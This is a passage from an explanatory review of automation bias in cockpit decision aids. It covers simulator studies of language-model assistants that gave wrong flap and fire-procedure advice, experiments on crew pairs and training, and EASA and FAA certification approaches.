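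Time pressure makes this worse. In one experiment described in the review, people who got an AI's estimate at the start were more likely to move away from a wrong one if they had more time. In another, people who had already decided were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation if they had more time. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. In a third, people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when the advice came before their decision. None of these participants were experts in the task.

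People also like these designs less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), clinicians who had to interpret a medical image before seeing the AI's advice found the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it immediately. They also felt that the advice slowed them down more. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and advice may naturally seem less useful to someone who already has an answer. But an airline would have trouble introducing a tablet that requires captains to make their own assessment first and then gives advice that seems to add little.

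A less demanding version would ask the pilot only for a goal. In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues showed six airline pilots a mock-up of a re-routing assistant for a flight from Marseille to Munich in bad weather. The pilot set priorities on a triangle whose corners stood for passenger comfort, airline profit and the pilot's own mental workload. The assistant then proposed routes and scored each one on all three.

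One version of the system proposed three routes, another proposed two, and a third could propose just one when the threat was minor. The pilots generally preferred three. They decided quickly when there was a single route, and the researchers suspect that they sometimes accepted it only because it was offered. They took longer when there were two or three routes, and compared them. Pilots found the workload goal hard to understand, so they would need training before they could state their priorities reliably.

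Setting a goal takes less time than choosing an airport, and it lets the pilot influence the recommendation before seeing it. But it does not require the pilot to think about the situation in detail. A pilot bound for Hamburg could put passenger comfort first without ever thinking about the other aircraft. The mock-up also treated safety as guaranteed and showed it as a fixed bar at 100% for every route, although that figure covers only the hazards in the program's data.

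## Assistants built on language models in simulated emergencies

Most of the aids in the earlier experiments could give only the kinds of answers their designers had planned, such as a ranked list of airports or a command to climb. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, answers in ordinary sentences, and a pilot can ask it about almost anything. It can find the relevant page of a long manual in seconds. But it can also state a wrong setting as fluently as a right one, and the pilot has little time to check.

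This flexibility could in principle help with a trap like the one at Hanover. Unlike the tablet, a language model isn't limited to fixed columns, and its training text probably includes many accounts of what happens when a busy airport closes. If a captain asked whether Hanover was a good choice, the model might mention the queue even without traffic data. This is speculation, because researchers have mostly tested these assistants on other problems.

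The drawback of a language model is that when it lacks a fact, it may give a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Nothing in the wording shows that the answer is false. The tablet, by contrast, showed nothing about traffic.

To reduce this risk, developers usually have the program look things up before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a simulated Airbus A320neo that works this way. The software cuts the manuals into short overlapping passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the pilot's question, finds the ten passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the language model with the question. This makes the answer more likely to come from the manuals, but the search can miss the right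 passage, and the model can still write something the passages do not support.

### Two take-offs from Telluride

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in simulated flights based on real mountain accidents. Each of the 23 volunteers played a commercial pilot who had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36, a light single-engine aeroplane, out of Telluride in Colorado. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C. Hot mountain air is thin, so the aeroplane could barely climb and performed as if it were at about 14,000 feet.

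One assistant, LISA, gave short alerts without being asked. It read the aeroplane's instruments and used rules and machine learning to compare the situation with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. On one flight, it warned the pilot against using the runway, gave a reminder to set the flaps and later gave alerts about airspeed. The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that could search aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. It answered only when a pilot typed or spoke a question. The researchers encouraged but did not require pilots to use their assistant.

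On the first flight, the engine produced too little power. The only sign was that the engine reached 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots had to abandon the take-off to pass. All the pilots with Claude took off, lost control and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident.

The researchers then explained the engine failure, reset the simulator and gave each pilot up to two attempts at another flight with a working engine. The aeroplane stood on a runway that faced the wind but led into a canyon. The safer plan was to take off in the opposite direction with the flaps up, then climb gradually to 14,500 feet without pulling the nose too high. Every pilot with LISA reached that height, while 36% of those with Claude did and the other 64% crashed.

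Nine of the eleven pilots with Claude did not consult it on this flight. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to frustration and lost trust, and many pilots disliked how long its answers were. The other two asked about the flaps. The aeroplane's handbook, which Claude could search, requires flaps up in those conditions. Claude instead gave them the setting that works best in most training aeroplanes, with the flaps slightly extended, and both pilots crashed.

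### A wrong answer that takes too long to check

Following the flap answer was a commission error, like shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. But pilots could have checked the fire warning against the other indicators on the panel within seconds, while checking the flap answer meant finding the right page in a 419-page handbook, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

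A wrong setting could be fatal when a pilot takes off in thin air, so checking the model's answer is worthwhile if there is time. Designers can make the check quicker by displaying the handbook page next to the answer. This would not help if the software found the wrong page, but the pilot would at least have something to read besides the answer.

The answer also agreed with what the pilots already believed. Most people learn to fly in aeroplanes that take off better with a little flap, and Arnold and colleagues think the model's error had the same origin. A captain has good reason to be more confident when a colleague who has read the handbook agrees. Agreement from a model that has the same bias as the captain is much weaker evidence. Radiologists similarly gain little when an AI detects a shadow on an X-ray that they have already noticed. In this case, the model's agreement removed a doubt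 that might have led the pilot to check the handbook.

### How much the comparison proves

Arnold and colleagues conclude that a naive assistant of this kind can increase the number of fatal accidents. The experiment cannot establish this, because no group flew without an assistant. The pilots who flew with Claude might all have crashed on the first flight even without it, since their survival depended on noticing a small drop in engine speed.

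On the second flight, the nine pilots who left the model alone are the closest thing to an unaided group. Seven of the eleven pilots with Claude crashed, including the two who asked about the flaps, so five of the nine others crashed as well. Even if the flap answers had made no difference, the chance that both of the pilots who asked would be among the seven was

$$\frac{7}{11} \times \frac{6}{10} \approx 0.38.$$

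The evidence that the model made crashes more likely therefore comes from the account of those two flights, not from the numbers. On those flights, the wrong setting reduced the aeroplane's performance and contributed to the loss of control. This convincingly illustrates how such an accident can happen, but two flights are too few to show how often it would.

LISA's advantage over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Eleven of the 23 pilots used Claude, which should leave 12 in LISA's group, but no whole number out of 12 rounds to 80%. The results exclude pilots who declined to fly, so the 80% for LISA's group may be eight out of ten. If so, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0002 for the first flight and 0.004 for the second.

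The reason LISA did better is much less clear. LISA read the instruments and gave short alerts without being prompted. The researchers told Claude which aeroplane and airports were involved, but they describe no connection between Claude and the instruments. On the first flight, a pilot would have had to notice the low engine speed before asking Claude about it, and by then would have had little need to ask. A language model that read the instruments and gave short warnings might have done as well as LISA.

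The test also suited LISA because it compares a flight with past accidents, and both test flights re-created past accidents. The paper does not say whether the researchers removed the reports of those accidents from LISA's data, and it does not report any flight on which LISA gave a false alert. In the icing experiment, wrong advice did great harm, especially when it came as a command, and LISA's short instructions could do similar harm when they are wrong. One new pilot instead deliberately ignored LISA and then blamed it for not preventing the accidents.

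Airline crews might also respond differently. Private pilots were over-represented among the volunteers. The volunteers flew alone on home-simulator equipment, and none of them had to choose an airport in flight.

### Short alerts

The brevity of LISA's alerts probably explains part of its success. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. For some participants, a voice assistant named every problem in full, in the order the problems arose. For others, it left out what they already knew from a briefing, saying "battery low" without naming the drone, for example, and used the time saved to announce another problem. People who heard the shorter alerts detected more problems, and did so sooner, without reporting more mental effort.

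However, the software in that experiment had a record of what each person had read in the briefing. A cockpit assistant would have to estimate what the crew knows. If it wrongly inferred that the crew knew which engine was on fire and left that out, the crew might shut down the wrong engine.

Another research prototype measures brain activity with infrared light to estimate the pilot's workload. A language model then adjusts how much guidance the pilot gets and whether it comes as text, sound or pictures. Eight licensed pilots have tried it in a virtual-reality cockpit, but its developers worked out the rules for adjusting guidance by studying preflight tasks, not emergencies.

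### Newer models and aircraft handbooks

Claude 3 Opus is an old language model. Newer ones can work through many emergency procedures, but they still make mistakes very similar to the flap answer. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergencies in two simulated light aeroplanes, a single-engine Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the second pilot, reading instruments and setting switches while an imaginary captain flew. It passed only if it completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule, and a violation still counted if the model later corrected the dangerous action.

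The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, passed 72.6% of its attempts, and the worst passed 12.3%. Every model tried each emergency three times. GPT-5.6-sol passed all three attempts at 39 of the 73 emergencies (53.4%), and 42 of the 102 attempts at the other 34. A pilot who had seen it handle one of those 34 correctly could easily trust it too much the next time.

The best model failed in more than a quarter of cases, but these failures would not necessarily have crashed the aeroplane. It broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its attempts. In two-thirds of the failures across all 12 models, the model achieved the essential result of the procedure but left other required settings wrong.

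Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed attempts by four of the other models. In 54.4% of them, the model was inconsistent, usually leaving out, for no visible reason, a step it performed on another attempt. A crew with the checklist in hand would probably catch most of these omissions. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for doing something that contradicted the handbook. These errors are harder to catch because the reasons often make sense.

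For example, the procedure for an engine fire in the Piper is to open that engine's cowl flap, a vent for cooling air. Three of the four models closed it to starve the fire of air. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four sometimes opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook requires the crew to wait until the fire is out. Closing a vent near a fire and clearing smoke from a cabin are generally reasonable, just as a little flap is right for most training aeroplanes, and a busy pilot might well find a model's explanation persuasive.

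Stronger models also seem to improve less on these mistakes than on others. Such shared reasons came up in four of the benchmark's twelve procedures, which account for 20 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol passed 40% of its attempts at those tasks, and 80% at 20 others on which the weakest models had done equally badly. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of the remaining ones will come with a plausible explanation. The researchers chose the two groups of tasks after seeing the results, however, so the gap may be smaller on new tasks.

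The benchmark mainly tests what the models remember. They had no handbook procedures or checklists to search, though an airline would presumably provide both. In the Telluride case, Claude had the handbook and still got the flaps wrong, but newer models may use documents better, and those released since the benchmark may score higher on it. No pilots took part who could have caught the models' mistakes or acted on them. The imaginary captain also kept the choice of airport, so the benchmark barely tests decisions about diversions.

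These results show that a written exam is a poor substitute for a practical test. Six of the models answered between 74% and 89% of 1,200 multiple-choice aviation questions correctly, but passed only 12% to 59% of their attempts at the simulated emergencies. Of two models with similar exam results, one had more than twice the other's pass rate in the simulator.

### Assistants that recommend and assistants that search

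Whether a language model makes a recommendation or supplies information depends partly on the question. A captain who asks for the crosswind limit gets a fact, and one who asks where to land gets a recommendation. The flap answer was both, because the correct setting is a fact about the aeroplane and also the setting the pilot should select next. Restricting an assistant to facts would therefore not prevent this kind of commission error.

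LeRAAT gives pilots recommendations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and live data from the flight simulator, including the aeroplane's warnings. When the fuel in the two wings became uneven on a simulated flight from Miami to San Francisco, the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports by runway length, weather and distance. On an approach to Seattle with two failed hydraulic pumps, it advised the pilot to land because more systems could fail if the flight continued. Unlike the tablet in the Hanover experiment, a language model has no fixed formula for ranking airports, and it could rank the same ones differently on another attempt.

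Three professional pilots tried LeRAAT, and all valued its advice on where to divert. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but with three pilots, this compares at most two people with one. Pilots who accept an answer without checking it will also be quick, whether or not the answer is right, and the researchers note that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. The pilots wanted the assistant to have more information about runway directions and official notices to pilots, which cover things like closed runways. Without those notices, it could recommend an airport where the aeroplane cannot land.

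Stanford researchers, some of whom also worked on LeRAAT, have tested another assistant with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beach, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, compares it to a highly advanced "Ctrl + F" document search. It runs on an iPad and searches checklists and manuals when, for example, a warning light comes on. It therefore mainly supplies information, though its developers also describe it as giving guidance and recommendations. Twenty-four test pilot students flew a real Learjet 25 with and without it, in scenarios with system failures that were hard to interpret. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and diagnosis. They were still analysing the results in January 2026, as FlightGlobal also reported, but had already built a version that talks to pilots and can process images.

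Collins Aerospace and Boeing have developed the assistant AIR-DA within JARVIS, an EU-funded research project. DLR (2025) tested it in a cockpit simulator, where 21 commercial pilots went through three situations with and without it. On the ground, it follows the radio conversation with air traffic control and helps the pilot carry out instructions. In cruise, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, it supports situation awareness and decision-making, so it seems to combine information with advice. DLR attributes these functions to "various AI algorithms" and does not mention a language model, so the results may be of little use for assessing the risk of fabricated answers. AIR-DA is also at an early stage. Its target, according to CORDIS, is level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which usually means that a technology works in a laboratory.

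| Assistant | What it gives the pilot | Type | Pilots who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Short warnings and instructions, without a question | Recommends actions | Up to 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus with aviation documents | Answers to questions | Information or recommendations, depending on the question | 11 |
| LeRAAT | Ranked airports and advice on what to do | Recommender | 3 |
| Stanford's iPad assistant | Relevant material from manuals and checklists, with some guidance | Mainly information | 24 |
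| AIR-DA | Help with radio instructions, situation awareness and decisions | Apparently both | 21 |

Broadly similar assistants are moving beyond the simulator. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes another European project, DARWIN, which has flown a digital co-pilot in a real aircraft with simulated emergencies. In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with the French language-model company Mistral AI that extends to on-board capabilities (Airbus, 2026). An Airbus specialist later named documentation and in-flight pilot assistance among the first uses, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026).

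The Air Force and AIR-DA trials should provide the comparison with unaided pilots that the Telluride experiment lacked. In November 2025, DLR had not yet evaluated its data, which include the pilots' decisions and eye-tracking records. Those records could show whether pilots still read their instruments when an assistant is available. But the public descriptions of both trials don't mention any flights in which the researchers had the assistant give a wrong answer, so the trials may not show whether pilots would notice one.

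## What training, a second pilot and certification rules can do

All of these assistants will sometimes be wrong, and whether the crew notices depends on more than the display's design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to the user and the organisation as well as to the technical design. If that is right, choosing between recommendations and contextual information solves only part of the problem. Airlines would also have to train pilots and organise crews so that somebody catches the errors, and regulators would have to ask for proof that these measures work.

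### Two people watching one aid

The second pilot on an airliner is already a safeguard against the first pilot's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person reduces automation bias, using the same four-part screen and fallible aid as the 1999 study. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false directions.

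On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false directions. Pairs did no better on either measure than students working alone, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in their 2000 journal article on the experiment.

This is surprising, because a pair should miss an event only if both people miss it. If each person misses a share $q$ of events, the pair misses

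$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they watch independently and 1 if they always miss the same events. With $q$ at about 0.31, the average here, two independent observers would miss only about 10% of events, or 0.6 out of six. A study with 48 crews of each kind would probably have detected an improvement that large. Either the students in a pair mostly missed the same events, or the second one was hardly looking.

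Some of this may be due to the multiplication problems or to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people on their own when spotting brief flashes on a screen. Both students also had the same aid, so both had the same reason to stop watching.

Airline pilots spend years learning to check each other, while these students had a few minutes' practice. NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots, all in two-person crews, and automation bias persisted. A second pilot therefore does not eliminate the bias, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, which leaves open whether a second pilot reduces it.

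### Telling people about the bias

The student experiment also compared three sets of instructions.

| What the students heard before flying | False directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check every direction | 3.31 |
| They must check every direction, because people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

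Explaining automation bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each direction, but this made no difference.

Skitka reports that the explanation also did significantly better than the plain order to check, but the published averages and spreads don't clearly support this. If the 96 crews were split evenly, the p-value is about 0.004 for the explanation compared with the ordinary instructions, but about 0.14 for the explanation compared with the order to check. The reported test statistic is over three times as large as these figures imply. The safest reading is that the order and the explanation together helped, but it is uncertain how much the explanation added.

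None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Training reduced commission errors, according to both Skitka's report and the journal abstract, though some accounts of this research have it the other way round. The difference makes sense because a false direction gives a trained person something to check at a definite moment, while a person can only catch an event the aid misses by watching all the time.

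A bad diversion recommendation can involve both kinds of error. Accepting Hanover looks like a commission error, but the evidence against it was not on the tablet. The pilot had to notice what the software had left out, and failing to do so is closer to the kind of error that training did not reduce. A course on automation bias might therefore help most when the recommended airport has an obvious fault, and least when the system does not account for the fault.

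Another of Skitka's studies suggests why people follow false directions. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aeroplane. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and how often the computer and the gauges were right. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people made commission errors in the flight task because they failed to look at the other evidence, not because they looked at it and discounted it.

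That is encouraging for training, because teaching pilots to look seems easier than changing their judgement. But the students read both pieces of evidence on paper, with the odds stated and no time pressure. Nobody can give a captain a comparable figure for how often an airport recommendation is right, because competent pilots disagree about which airport is the right choice.

It is also unknown how long the benefit of such training lasts. The students heard the warning shortly before they flew, whereas a pilot might hear it months before an emergency and see the software work well on every flight in between. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, a pilot's trust falls after noticing a failure, which suggests that practice would work better than a lecture. An airline could include a wrong recommendation in its regular simulator sessions, without telling pilots which one is wrong,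 and also measure how many of them accept it.

### Accountability and habits of thought

Airlines could instead hold pilots responsible for how they use the software. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested this in the 1998 experiment with the false fire warning and found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who themselves felt more accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

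This pattern comes from an analysis done after the experiment, so it may reflect the pilots' personalities more than the effect of accountability. Conscientious people may both feel responsible and check their instruments. Imposed accountability might fail with professionals because a captain is already legally responsible for the aeroplane, and an experimenter can't add much to that. For the same reason, an airline is unlikely to achieve much by merely writing "the pilot remains responsible" in its manual.

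Some pilots may also be better than others at resisting the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a headset and its case cost €110 together, and the headset costs €100 more than the case, many people first think the case costs €10, but it costs €5.

*Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study by Aoife Mohan, Boban Simonovic and colleagues in which 104 pilots from one international airline faced an engine failure and a loss of instruments at a high-altitude airport, both in a full-motion simulator. Trained examiners graded the pilots, who had to make decisions such as whether to continue, divert or return. Pilots who did better on a cognitive reflection test made better decisions, as did those with more flying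 hours. Experience made the most difference to pilots with low reflection scores and may have partly compensated for them.

Performance was best at a moderate workload and fell when demands became excessive. Neither the pilots' stress nor their own ratings of how well they monitor their thinking significantly predicted their decisions. The finding on self-ratings is a reason to be cautious about relying on self-assessment, though the researchers suspect that the questionnaire was a weak measure.

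Reflective pilots might have thought of the traffic at Hanover, since the recommended airport is a tempting first answer, but the study can't confirm this because it did not give pilots advice from software. It also measured reflection without trying to improve it, and pilots took the test after their flights, so a bad session in the simulator could have affected their scores. Simonovic wants to develop training in this kind of thinking, which would be a more direct test. The result is a reason to try such training, but not to expect it to work until someone has tested it.

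### Skills that the software takes over

Pilots can catch a bad recommendation only if they can make the comparison unaided. People lose skills they do not use, though the evidence from cockpits is mixed. In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

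A single test cannot prove that these pilots were once better at it. But choosing an airport is the same sort of mental work, so the result is more worrying for diversion software than for autopilots.

Most pilots rarely divert, so a program that appears only in emergencies would take away little practice at diverting. But on ordinary flights pilots do practise keeping a backup plan up to date, and a system like EIAAA, which always displays the three best airports, could replace that habit. Continuous hints might also weaken it, but they leave the pilot to turn the facts into a plan. Airlines could limit the loss with a procedure similar to decide-first designs, in which crews name their own alternate before they look at the list.

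### What European rules would require

Regulators could require manufacturers and airlines to deal with these problems before a system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out its approach in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, sorting AI by how it shares work with people (EASA, 2026). The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in a diversion |
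|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, without direct interaction with users or a link to decisions | Sorts old diversion reports in the background |
| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide | Marks a wet runway, or recommends Hanover |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Enters the route to Hanover while the crew supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Diverts and lands without a pilot |

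Level 1 covers help with both information and decisions, so the main dispute about diversion software falls entirely within it. A display that only marks problems would be at the same level as one that recommends an airport, although pilots may rely on them very differently.

Besides considering the level, EASA wants the amount of evidence to grow with the risk and with the degree of reliance on the system. It suggests that AI tools aviation organisations use in their work may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify the output.

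If regulators applied the same idea to cockpit advice, "independently" would be the important word. Rereading the software's own data would not count as an independent check, and the experiments give little reason to assume that pilots will check what the data leave out. This would weaken any argument a developer could make that the software needs less scrutiny because the captain checks every recommendation.

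EASA recognises that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants that person to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. Users should also have enough information to understand the system's function, assumptions and limits, in detail that suits the situation.

This matches what pilots asked for after the Hanover experiment. But the researchers had told them the system's limits beforehand, and most of those who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic. A list of limits in a manual would meet the requirement but probably change little. EASA also suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal situations, and whether the developer's tests cover abnormal and extreme cases. A regulator could use those questions to require developers to test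 flights in which the recommendation is wrong.

Overreliance has become more central in EASA's drafting. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides about the new rules, shows it moving from the ethics objectives to the part on human factors, which deals with how people work with the system, while an objective on the risk of de-skilling stays in the ethics part. The move seems sensible because a developer can measure overreliance in a simulator. Europe's existing human-factors standard for cockpit equipment, CS 25.1302, predates AI of this kind.

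Certification rules for AI are still mostly proposals. EASA published its first set of proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's page for the proposal, it responds to the chapter on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It contains general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal is meant to apply those standards to each area of aviation, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

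Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had published neither its replies nor the second proposal, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Developers of cockpit aids therefore know the general direction of the rules but not the final requirements. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft extending its technical guidance to more autonomous (Level 3) systems, including operations where the human is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

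At its September conference, EASA also showed ten AI systems, the finalists from 50 entries. One of them, Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, is named after the German memory aid and helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Flagging uncertainty might prompt a crew to pause, as the hyphen in FOR-DEC is meant to. However, being a finalist does not mean a system is approved, and the conference audience chose the winners by vote.

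### The American approach

The FAA has published less than EASA about how people should work with AI. Its main document is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. According to The Air Current, it has seven guiding principles, takes an incremental approach and emphasizes treating AI as a tool, not a human. Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that it has no timetable. In its own roadmap, EASA expects AI assistance for pilots this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

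The FAA planned to follow the roadmap with a policy statement towards the end of 2024. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the statement would tell companies to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification with the agency early in development. This approach lets the FAA judge each system on its own merits, but a company cannot look up in advance what it must prove about pilots' reliance on its system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, still describes technical uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

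Treating AI as a tool affects crew training. Airlines teach crew resource management, a set of habits for drawing on everyone's knowledge and speaking up about mistakes. They introduced it some 40 years ago after accidents that investigators blamed on crews, and later extended it to cabin and ground staff. Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA have worked on extending it to automation. Some of the habits carry over well, such as checking what information a source has before relying on it. Others don't, because a first officer who disagrees with the captain may know something the captain does not and can say what it is, whereas a bare ranking comes with no explanation.

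The FAA and EASA are trying to align their approvals. In 2026 they agreed to speed up the introduction of automated technology and expand the use of portable devices in the cockpit, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Most of the diversion aids tested so far run on portable devices, so they may reach crews before regulators have decided how to assess overreliance.

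### Flying with one pilot

Better software also strengthens the commercial case for smaller crews. Manufacturers including Airbus and Dassault have worked on letting one pilot fly the cruise phase of long-haul flights while the other rests. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The concerns included fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking.

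Pilots' unions reject single-pilot airliners altogether. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls the idea "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and wants at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. The Air Line Pilots Association, which has more than 80,000 members in the United States and Canada, plans to keep opposing single-pilot airliners, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*. Developers of advisory software do not necessarily disagree. Kairós presents its product as help for a crew and insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker. That promise would still hold with only one pilot in the cockpit, so it does not settle whether airliners need two.

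Unions want to protect pilots' jobs and airlines want to save on salaries, so the evidence matters more than either side's slogans. The evidence on automation bias supports the unions less than one might expect, since in Skitka's study, pairs did no better than students working alone. A second pilot is useful in other ways, such as taking over from a sick colleague or flying while the other talks to the airline. But whether that pilot catches a bad recommendation depends on whether the two think independently.

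Applying the formula for pairs to the Hanover results shows how much this could matter. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic, so $q$ is 0.75. Two such pilots working independently would both overlook it 56% of the time. If they read the same list together and their oversights had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 66%. With the plain table, one pilot in eight overlooked the traffic, so two pilots working independently would both overlook it less than 2% of the time. Each rate comes from eight pilots, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a second pilot is a much better safeguard when the software has not already led both towards the same answer.

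The copilots on Flight 3378 and in the Tupolev near Überlingen both noticed the problem, but neither crew changed its plan in time. A procedure would have to give the dissenting pilot's view some weight. For example, one pilot could choose an airport from the raw reports while the other looks at the recommendation, and they could compare the two before turning. If they disagree, they have a specific question to settle. This would take longer and would be no use in a fire, and none of the crew experiments cited here tested it.

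A pilot flying alone cannot divide the work this way. Someone on the ground could take the second role, as in NASA's trials of the landing planner, but would not be much of an independent check if they worked from the same ranking. A second program with the same data or training might be even less independent, because language models can make the same mistakes, as several did with the cowl flap in *AeroCopilotBench*.
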